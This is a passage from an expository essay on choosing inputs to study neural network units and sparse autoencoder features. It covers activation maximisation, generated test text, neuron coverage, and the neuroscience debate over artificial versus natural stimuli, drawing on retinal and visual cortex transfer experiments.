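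Small samples can also make real effects look unreliable. One of the collections that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for comparison had only 40 pairs. When they split it in half, the units selected with one half matched those selected with the other less closely than the full collection's units matched BLiMP's. They attribute this to having only 20 pairs in each half.

### Real inputs chosen for spread

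A researcher who wants even coverage without inventing inputs can select a well-spread subset of real data. *Farthest-point sampling* starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example farthest from all those already chosen. This distance is usually between the network's internal activations, and it reflects meaning better than distance between pixels or letters.

Ghosh and colleagues used this method to select varied training data for SAEs. It favoured large activations. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average activation size was 19% higher than in the full stream of 500 million tokens when they kept 50 million, and 29% higher when they kept 5 million. The resulting SAEs had higher autointerpretability scores than those trained on randomly selected data in 79% of matched comparisons, but they were worse at reconstructing the model's activations.

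When researchers probe a fixed unit, a similar shift would probably bias its activation statistics. Importance weights could not easily correct this, because farthest-point sampling does not give each example a known chance of selection. For both variety and an unbiased average, a better option is to group the data into clusters and draw at random from each. Rare kinds of input then get enough examples, and researchers can weight the results by cluster size to estimate the average for the whole dataset.

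## Inputs made by generative models or by search

Existing datasets contain only inputs that someone has collected. Random noise provides new inputs, but almost none of them resemble what a network receives in use. Researchers can also search for an input that makes a unit respond in a chosen way, or use a generative model trained on real images or text to produce realistic examples. Many methods combine search with a generative model.

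### Searching for the strongest response

*Activation maximisation* looks for the input that activates a unit most strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic version for images. It starts from a random image $x_0$, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

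$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\nabla f(x_t).$$

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The search stops after a set number of steps or when the activation reaches a target.

Adjusting the pixels directly usually produces a fine-grained pattern that a person can't recognise, even if the network classifies it as a bell pepper. Researchers therefore penalise unnatural images, blur or shift the image slightly at each step, or search only among images that a *generator network* can produce. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image, so the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels.

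A search returns a single extreme point, and different random starts often lead to similar images. One point can't provide an activation statistic such as a firing rate. Suppose a search covers values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −2 and 2. One unit computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$ and another computes $\max(0,\,20(x_1+x_2)-78)$. Both have a minimum of 0 and reach their maximum of 2 at (2, 2), so these results don't distinguish the units. But on independent standard Gaussian inputs, the first fires 7.9% of the time and the second 0.3%.

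Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows a unit's lowest and highest activations and an input that produces each, and uses them to predict its activation on other inputs. For any prediction rule, some neural network has the same two extremes but differs from the prediction by at least half the unit's range on some input. Always guessing the midpoint would never be off by more than that. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how well the extremes of ordinary trained units predict the rest of their behaviour.

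The same team also compared how a trained image classifier processes synthetic images and photographs. They generated images to maximise the output unit for each class, then compared the activations in earlier layers with those for photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images' activations were about as similar to those for photographs of the right class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. An image can strongly activate the right output unit without activating the earlier units that photographs normally activate.

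### Sampling a chosen range of activation

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that real images seldom produce activations near the maximum. Their method instead looks for varied, realistic images whose activation lies between two chosen values, $z_1$ and $z_2$. With a generator $G$ and codes $c_1,\dots,c_n$, they solve

$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\ \sum_{i,j}\big\lVert E(G(c_i))-E(G(c_j))\big\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_1\le f(G(c_i))\le z_2\ \text{ for every } i.$$

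The constraint keeps every image in the chosen range, and the sum rewards images that differ from each other. The encoder $E$, made from the early part of an image classifier, turns each image into 4,096 numbers. The method compares these numbers because comparing pixels directly would make the result too sensitive to tiny changes. The generator keeps the images realistic, and without it they look like noise.

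Solving for hundreds of images at once takes too much time and memory, so the pair start with ten and stop as soon as all ten are in range. They then take small steps that push the images apart while the constraint keeps them in range, and save the new images from each step. Finding the first ten took about four minutes on one graphics processor, and about 85 more steps produced the other 490.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán applied this to a neuron in the image classifier CaffeNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector. Activations of 170 to 200 came mostly from human faces, while dog faces appeared between 260 and 300. Activation maximisation alone would probably have missed the human faces. They conclude that the neuron prefers furry faces, but dogs also differ from people in the shape of the snout and ears. Hand-designed images that vary fur and face shape separately could show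 which of these the neuron responds to.

The method deliberately spreads out the 500 images, so they can't be used to estimate how often anything occurs. The encoder is part of CaffeNet, the network under study, and the generator learned to produce images from that encoder's output. When comparing two images, the method may therefore give little weight to differences that CaffeNet ignores.

### Predicting a unit's response from synthetic images

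An explanation of a unit should help people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether reference images do this for units from the image classifier Inception V1. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or images generated by activation maximisation.

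In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task harder. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Supporters of the method believe that synthetic images isolate what causes the response, so these images should have an advantage in this task over photographs, where a dog's eye, for example, nearly always appears with the rest of the dog.

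Guessing would give 50% in every row of the table.

| Task and reference images | No references | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs; nine strong and nine weak examples | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs; one strong example | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| One photograph with different parts covered; nine strong examples | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

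Photographs clearly outperformed synthetic images in the first task, and people who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. One objection is that testing on photographs favours photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair for questions about a unit in use, but it leaves open whether synthetic images better describe how the unit responds to unusual inputs.

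In the second task, synthetic images had no real advantage, and neither kind of reference helped much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, which requires no information about the unit, was correct 63% of the time.

Later work suggested that natural and synthetic reference images are both less informative than they had seemed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that photographs worked better as references than synthetic images in all nine models they tested. They then repeated the task on two models, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell nearly to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but could predict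 little about activations only slightly lower.

Some of the original accuracy also came from elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Elimination inflates the older accuracies, but it probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs, which persisted when participants saw only strong examples.

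These results don't cover every way of making synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tested a newer method, MACO, with a similar covering task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the visualisation condition significantly predicted accuracy among 174 participants in a test of this kind. One condition showed no visualisation, so this result alone doesn't show that one method beats another.

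### Optimised inputs for a language model

Activation maximisation is harder to apply to text because a search can't move smoothly from one word to the next. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) avoided this by letting the search blend words. Their input was a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each item in BERT's vocabulary. A real word has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, but the search could choose any values.

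One study optimised an input for each of 924 neurons and compared it with the single word that activated the neuron most. The average activation was 42.5 for the optimised inputs and 1.3 for the words. But the optimised inputs didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, about the same as between unrelated words. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the optimised input wasn't the one that activated the neuron most.

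Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single neurons don't encode words. They acknowledge that the search may instead have found adversarial inputs, like the noise patterns that a classifier labels as bell peppers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. BERT never receives a blend of thousands of words in ordinary use, so an activation of 42.5 on one doesn't show that the neuron encodes a meaning that words can't express. The only real inputs in the comparison were words on their own, and words in a sentence might activate a neuron more.

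The method worked better on large groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the team chose the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and searched for an input that activated them all. The word nearest to the resulting input was the original one in 67% of cases, but never when the groups had only ten neurons. Requiring an input to activate many neurons at once seems to rule out most of the meaningless inputs that can activate a single neuron.

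### Writing new examples of a feature

Language models can now write realistic text, which avoids meaningless blends. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used such text in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to test whether SAE features fire reliably. A feature that fires only on harmful requests might still miss most of them, just as the invented unit missed most bread recipes.

For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short passages that activated the feature, including the ten with the highest activations, and wrote ten new passages with the same properties. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini was not given a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't cause low sensitivity.

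They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Eight features with autointerpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of exactly zero.

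A generated passage might fail to activate a feature because it is poorly written, so people compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples that did activate the feature. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of other passages that did activate the feature. Most failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor writing.

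Tian and colleagues suggest a different cause for three of the eight features with zero sensitivity. The new passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature, so there was no earlier text for context. Across all features, passages failed more often when these words came early, although most such passages still activated the feature. Adding a neutral opening sentence and retesting the eight features would show how many still have zero sensitivity.

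Ten passages also give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. Even if the passages were independent, a feature that fires on 20% of such text would score zero about 11% of the time. With more than a thousand features, a few zeros could easily come from features whose true sensitivity is low but not zero.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. Larger SAEs have more specific features, so absorption might explain some of the decline. The averages cover only features that fire fairly often and still fire when the surrounding text is cut short. These criteria excluded 79% of features in the largest SAEs, and rare features or those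 that need long contexts could behave differently.

### Letting a model choose the next test

In an adaptive loop, a language model reads some examples, proposes what the unit responds to, writes inputs to test the proposal, and revises it based on the resulting activations. This allows new inputs to be chosen after unexpected results, which a fixed set of generated inputs does not.

The first proposal for the invented unit would be "bread recipes". The model would write some, find that most don't activate the unit, and look for what the ones that do have in common. If they all mention a hot oven, the next test might put hot ovens in other kinds of text. That could lead to kilns and furnaces, which were missing from the top examples.

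*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, describes a system in which a vision-language model generates and edits pictures to test hypotheses about a unit. Liu and colleagues similarly test hypotheses about SAE features in repeated rounds, and Ma and colleagues search for counterexamples to such hypotheses.

The loop still tests descriptions only on inputs the model generates. If the model never generates an input about kilns, its description can pass every test without accounting for them. Revising until a description passes also inflates the final score. Suppose a description predicts 70% of responses correctly, and passing a test requires at least nine correct predictions out of ten. The description has a 15% chance of passing one test. If the model tries ten such descriptions, each on ten new inputs, the chance that at least one passes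 is 80%. The final description therefore needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used in the revisions, preferably from another source.

### Covering each unit's range

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. *Neuron coverage* applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of units that exceed a threshold on at least one test input. A finer version divides each unit's range of activations on the training data into equal bands and measures the share of bands that the tests reach. Another version counts the units whose activations fall outside that range on at least one test input.

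The invented unit's range from 0 to 10 can be divided into five bands. Its 20 top examples might fall only in the highest two. Adding one passage about kilns and two about other baking could fill the remaining three. Inverse-set sampling could also help, because it can target any band that the existing inputs miss.

Tests can reach full coverage and still miss kinds of input that matter. For example, five passages could reach all five bands without including any of the 320 bread recipes that fail to activate the unit. Search can also raise coverage without making the tests more useful. Baeumel and colleagues' optimised inputs raised neurons to about 33 times their highest activation on single words. Those activations would count as new coverage, although nobody would send such inputs.

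The evidence that higher coverage finds more faults is weak. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating inputs to raise coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and predictions that favoured particular classes. Low coverage can still usefully show that some units have barely responded to the tests, but coverage is a poor target for generating inputs.

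### The generator's own distribution

A generator replaces the data's distribution with its own, which is easy to overlook when the examples look realistic. Suppose a unit is equally likely to fire on human and dog faces, but the generator produces dog faces three times as often as human ones. Three quarters of the generated faces that activate the unit will show dogs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit is more responsive to dogs.

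In general, if $p_G(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces $x$, then keeping only the inputs that activate the unit gives

$$p(x\mid\text{fires})\propto p_G(x)\,\Pr(\text{fires}\mid x).$$

The first factor comes entirely from the generator, and only the second describes the unit. Some search methods combine the two explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that takes a step towards a higher activation, a step towards a more realistic image and a small random step for variety. The image model that the researcher supplies determines what counts as realistic.

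Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to generators because nobody can tell which parts of an image come from the network under study rather than the generator. Their method adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images. It needs no generator, but for units inside the network, the references are image patches that activate the unit strongly, so the result depends on the dataset and on the rule for selecting patches from it.

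Generated text can have less variety than real text. In Tian and colleagues' study, two generated passages for the same feature shared a sequence of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real examples. The difference is modest, but the model that wrote the passages was told to match the variety of the examples. A model asked only to write bread recipes might vary them less.

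Researchers can seldom use importance weights here, because they rarely know how likely each input is in deployment, and image generators often don't provide the probability of the images they generate. A practical check is to repeat the test with a different generator, although two generators trained on similar data may leave out the same kinds of input.

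## Whether findings from one kind of input hold for another

A researcher can describe a unit using one kind of input, then measure how well the description predicts the unit's activations on another kind. Repeating a test with a second generator is one case of this. Neuroscientists have used the general check on nerve cells for years, and have argued for even longer about whether it is better to start with artificial or natural inputs.

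### Two kinds of input, four scores

A researcher can fit a description of a neuron on either of two kinds of input and test it on either kind, which gives four scores. The test inputs should not have been used for fitting.

Suppose a unit computes

$$f(x)=x_1+4\max(0,\,x_2-3),$$

and its two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0. Their standard deviation is 1 in noise and 3 in natural data, since real images often contain much stronger patterns than noise does. The researcher describes the unit as a weighted sum of its inputs. In noise, $x_2$ exceeds 3 only 0.13% of the time, so the best description is almost exactly $x_1$. In natural data it exceeds 3 about 16% of the time, and the best description is $x_1+0.63x_2$. The correlations between predicted and actual activations are:

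| | Tested on noise | Tested on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on noise | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Fitted on natural data | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The scores of 1.00 and 0.82 measure how well a weighted sum can do on the kind of input used to fit it, and the scores of 0.69 and 0.85 measure how well each description transfers to the other kind. Scores are best compared within a column, because prediction is easier on some inputs than on others. On noise, the description fitted on natural data scores 0.85, which is 0.15 below the description fitted on noise. Comparing that 0.85 with the same description's 0.82 on natural data would hide the drop.

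The 0.82 also shows that a weighted sum is too simple for this unit. A network always gives the same activation for the same input, so with enough data, any shortfall from 1 in this cell of the table comes from the description. Nerve cells' responses vary from one repeat to the next, which lowers the best possible score. A description with an extra term for large values of $x_2$ would score 1 on both kinds of input if the researcher fitted it on natural data. Fitting that term on noise would be very hard, because only about one in 1,000 noise inputs has $x_2$ above 3.

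Researchers can also fit a model on a mixture of two kinds of input and test it on a third. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* models each of 492 cells from mouse retinas using its responses to random checkerboards and some natural scenes, then tests the models on other natural scenes and on moving striped patterns.

### The dispute over artificial stimuli

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on how to study vision. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that researchers should build models of visual neurons from responses to artificial stimuli and use natural images only to test them. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) argues that natural stimuli are vital for understanding the early visual system.

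Rust and Movshon's best argument is that patterns in photographs are correlated, so a neuron that fires when a certain pattern appears may be responding to that pattern or to something that usually accompanies it. This is a milder form of the problem with a dataset in which $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Statistical corrections exist, but when the system's structure is unknown, they require assumptions about what the neuron computes, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

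Rust and Movshon also appeal to the history of research on the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The standard model of the 1980s passed the image through one or two linear filters, followed by a simple nonlinearity. By 2005, researchers had added several mechanisms to it. For example, gain controls adjust a neuron's responses according to the overall brightness or contrast, and stimuli outside the area a neuron normally responds to can suppress its response. Rust and Movshon say all these discoveries came from synthetic stimuli. They think a model that predicts responses to natural scenes badly probably does so because it leaves out these known mechanisms.

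They add that nobody has shown V1 neurons responding to natural stimuli in a way the newer model can't capture. But they also acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell. This makes the evidence weaker than it sounds, because without a fitted model there are no predictions to test.

Felsen and Dan start from the goal of understanding how the brain processes the stimuli that animals encounter. That requires knowing how neurons respond to those stimuli, but most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple ones. An experiment by Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) supports their concern that these ideas may not hold for natural stimuli. The team identified visual features that neurons respond to, then measured the neurons' sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random stimuli. *Complex cells*, which respond to a pattern wherever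 it falls within a small region, were markedly more sensitive to the features in natural images, but *simple cells*, whose responses depend more on its position, were not.

The cause was the *phase* structure of natural images. Any image is a sum of waves, and their phase, meaning how they line up, produces the edges. Two images made of the same waves at the same strengths can therefore look completely different. Measuring a complex cell's sensitivity only with random stimuli would underestimate its sensitivity in a natural scene.

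Rust and Movshon respond to this kind of finding by arguing that researchers can use natural images to reveal a failure, but need stimuli designed to test a particular hypothesis to find the missing mechanism. Felsen and colleagues' result partly supports this, because ordinary photographs have both natural phases and natural wave strengths, and only manipulated images can separate the two. But the result also suggests that a researcher who never used natural images might not have known there was anything to explain.

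Rust and Movshon, who defend artificial stimuli, agree with advocates of natural stimuli that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes. They also accept natural stimuli for exploring higher areas of the brain, where researchers know little about the circuits. Researchers are in a similar position with most units deep in a neural network. They know the weights but rarely have a good hypothesis about what a given unit computes before looking at data. Movshon later defended artificial stimuli again at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*.

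### A natural dataset with a gap

A model can do well on a large natural dataset and still get a basic effect wrong. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) show this with a model of human vision in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*. The model's last stage splits an image into patterns of different sizes and orientations, then reduces each response according to the strength of neighbouring responses. They had tuned the model to match people's ratings of how visible distortions such as noise and compression artefacts were in photographs.

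The model failed to reproduce *cross-masking*, the way one pattern affects how visible a different pattern is. Coarse stripes are harder to see on a background of coarse stripes than on one of fine stripes, and fine stripes are harder to see on fine stripes. The database has no systematic examples of this. Its photographs and distortions vary in many ways at once, so a model can match the ratings well without reproducing cross-masking.

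Martinez-Garcia and colleagues fixed the problem by adding interactions between patterns of different sizes and adjusting them until the model behaved correctly on artificial stripes. The new model remained competitive on the photographs, so the ratings alone gave little reason to prefer it, but one simple picture of stripes on striped backgrounds showed the difference between the two models.

In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) similarly warn that a test made of natural images is not realistic if the images leave out the variation that makes the task hard. They ran a simple model of V1, which should be bad at recognising objects, on a standard test made of natural photographs, and it outperformed the best object recognition systems of the time.

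### Noise and movies in the primate retina

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran the full two-by-two test on 172 retinal ganglion cells from marmosets, which are small monkeys. These cells send the eye's signals to the brain. Most respond to light in a small central area, and light in the surrounding area has the opposite effect. *ON* cells respond to increases in brightness and *OFF* cells to decreases.

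The team placed each retina on a grid of electrodes and showed it white noise, then a natural movie with simulated eye movements. For each cell, they fitted one model to the noise responses and another to the movie responses, using the same number of frames for both. Each model had separate spatial and temporal filters for the centre and the surround, and a final nonlinearity.

The study tested transfer by keeping the spatial filters from one stimulus and refitting everything else on the other. Any drop in accuracy should then come from the spatial filters rather than from a change in the cell's timing or overall sensitivity. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Its figures for transferred filters are calculated by subtracting the losses that the study reports.

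| Cell type | Noise test, noise filters | Noise test, movie filters | Movie test, movie filters | Movie test, noise filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget (51 cells) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| OFF parasol (69) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ON parasol (36) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Large OFF (16) | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

On both noise and movies, filters fitted to that stimulus did better than filters transferred from the other. The noise filters transferred well to movies, losing 0.02 to 0.08, while the movie filters lost 0.08 to 0.20 on noise.

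The two sets of filters could differ substantially despite the small losses on movies. Most of the variation in the movies is in large, smooth patches of light and dark, and any filter of roughly the right size will respond to those correctly. The filters differed more in how they treated fine detail, which has very little effect on the movie score. A description can therefore transfer well to natural data and still be wrong about inputs that are uncommon there.

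In all four groups, the filter's surround was stronger with movies than with noise, and in OFF midget cells its centre was also larger. A second model, in which all 225 values of the spatial filter were free to vary, also had stronger surrounds in every group and larger centres in OFF midget cells.

### More filters from natural scenes

Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, compared how neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats responded to white noise and to natural scenes. They alternated blocks of the two image types, each with 12,000 images, and matched their overall contrast. Their model allowed several filters per cell, and they chose the number by testing its predictions on held-out data.

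In 78% of cells, natural scenes revealed more filters than noise did, while noise revealed more in only 8%. One cell had three filters with natural scenes and one with noise. Almasi and colleagues report that the extra filters are not explained by the cells' higher firing rate during natural scenes (7.8 spikes per second, against 4.4 during noise), although more spikes do give the model more data.

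They then asked whether the two sets of filters contradicted each other. They removed the part of each noise filter that was not a combination of the cell's natural-scene filters, refitted the nonlinearities, and tested the reduced model on new noise. Predictions did not get significantly worse for 90% of cells. Noise seems to have revealed some of what natural scenes revealed, and little else. This is only modest evidence, though, because the test could have missed small losses.

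The likely reason for the extra filters is that noise rarely contains strong examples of the patterns these cells respond to. One typical filter's output covered a range of 1.7 on noise and 5.9 on natural scenes, although both had the same overall contrast. This resembles the example above of a unit that ignores $x_2$ until $x_2$ exceeds 3.

In an earlier experiment, Talebi and Baker (2012) fitted models to simple cells in area 18, another visual area, using natural images, white noise or flashed bars, and tested each model on all three. Models fitted on natural images transferred best. In the retina, by contrast, Vystrčilová and colleagues found that filters fitted on noise transferred better.

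A blog post, xcorr's *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), finds the conclusion convincing but suggests that the fitting method favoured natural images. As the post describes it, Talebi and Baker started with all the weights at zero and improved them in small steps, stopping when predictions on held-out data got worse. If the rows of $X$ are the stimuli and $y$ holds the responses, the first step and the best linear fit are in the directions

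$$X^{\top}y\qquad\text{and}\qquad (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

For white noise, $X^{\top}X$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the first gradient step points almost directly towards the least-squares solution, and stopping early mainly makes the weights smaller. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are correlated, so the first steps lead towards smooth filters, and stopping early keeps them smooth. Real filters are usually fairly smooth, so this bias gives natural images an advantage unrelated to what they reveal about the cell. Favouring smooth filters to the same degree when fitting to noise would make the comparison fairer.

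Another criticism in the post is that fitting the filter first and the nonlinearity afterwards can distort the filter, and the distortion may depend on the stimuli. The post also recommends refitting the nonlinearity for each new kind of stimulus, because gain controls change a cell's threshold and sensitivity. Vystrčilová and colleagues address both points by fitting the filters and nonlinearity together, then refitting the nonlinearity before testing transfer.

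### Misfit or adaptation

A description can fail to transfer for two main reasons. One is misfit, where the cell computes a single fixed function but a simple model captures a different part of it with each kind of input. The other is adaptation, where the cell itself changes when the stimuli change. The example with $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows that misfit alone can produce losses in both directions, so such losses are not evidence of adaptation.

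Vystrčilová and colleagues favour adaptation. They argue that if the noise filters were simply more accurate, they would include the surround, a well-established feature of these cells. Since the surround was missing, they conclude that the cells don't use it during noise. But a fixed function could produce the same result. The surround covers many small squares of noise that vary independently, so light and dark mostly cancel out. If the surround only has an effect above some threshold, noise would rarely reach that threshold.

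The study also looked for a reason the cells would adapt. According to the theory of *efficient coding*, the retina should remove predictable patterns from its signals. Natural movies contain more of these patterns than noise does, and a stronger surround could help remove them. However, the measured surrounds had a noticeable effect on these patterns only in ON parasol cells, where it was about 10% of the maximum possible, compared with 88% for filters designed for the purpose. So efficient coding gives only limited support to the adaptation explanation.

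The best way to separate the explanations is to show the same short test stimulus during both noise and movies. If the cell's response to it depends on what came before, the cell has adapted. Vystrčilová and colleagues say this would have been ideal, but they had no such recordings.

Almasi and colleagues also conclude that cells adapt, although model misfit would explain their results about equally well. The filters found with noise were mostly a subset of those found with natural inputs, which would happen whether noise failed to drive some of a cell's filters or the cell turned them off during noise. Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, addressed one source of misfit with a method that estimates filters without bias even from natural scenes. They also matched the noise to the natural scenes in brightness and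 contrast, and still found different filters in cat V1. This makes a statistical artefact less likely, but a cell whose function is fixed but more complicated than the model allows could still give different filters for the two kinds of input.

*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* uses a deep network fitted only to responses to natural movies. When tested on standard artificial stimuli, such as moving bars and flickering light, the network reproduced well-known features of real cells' responses. A deep network can represent much more complicated functions than a few filters can, so this result suggests that some failures of transfer come from models that are too simple. It doesn't rule out adaptation as a cause, because reproducing known features is easier than predicting every response, and a model that takes in several frames can learn some short-term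 adaptation from the movies.

### The same test for artificial units

A network with frozen weights can't adapt to new inputs, so if a description of a neuron holds for one kind of input but not another, either the description is incomplete or the data were insufficient to fit it.

This holds only if "input" means everything the network receives. Many networks include *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's activations according to their spread. Adding a strong pattern to one part of an image can therefore change a unit's response to another, unchanged part. In a language model, the activation on a word also depends on the words before it. A researcher who treats a single word or image patch as the input will see what looks like adaptation. *Batch normalisation* normally uses averages stored during training, but if the researcher leaves the network in training mode, a unit's activation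 depends on the other inputs in the same batch.

All of this is easy to check in a network, because the researcher can put the same word or patch into both kinds of input and compare the activations. That experiment wasn't possible with the retinal recordings.

Some studies of artificial units have already filled part of the two-by-two table. Borowski and colleagues filled the column for natural tests, measuring an accuracy of 82% with synthetic images as references and 92% with photographs. Filling the other column would require participants to predict responses to synthetic images, and would show whether photographs are also the more helpful references for unusual inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron can get a different label from a second dataset. This is a less direct test, because two different labels might predict the neuron's activations about equally well, and the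 same label might predict them well on only one dataset.

For SAE features, the complete test could use web pages and chats. A language model would write one description of each feature from web pages and another from chats, and both descriptions would be used to predict activations on new examples of each kind. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores vary greatly between draws from a single corpus, so each pairing of description source and test source needs several draws. All the descriptions should be tested on the same passages, including some that don't activate the feature. If the chat description scores higher on chats and the web description scores higher on web pages, both by more than the variation between draws, the feature needs a description that covers both.

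The test can also show whether generated inputs are good substitutes for real ones. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* describes a generator of realistic animal calls for studying hearing. Neuron models fitted on the generated calls predicted responses as well as models fitted on natural calls. This is more useful evidence than people's judgement that the calls sound real, because a generator could leave out features that people don't notice but neurons respond to.
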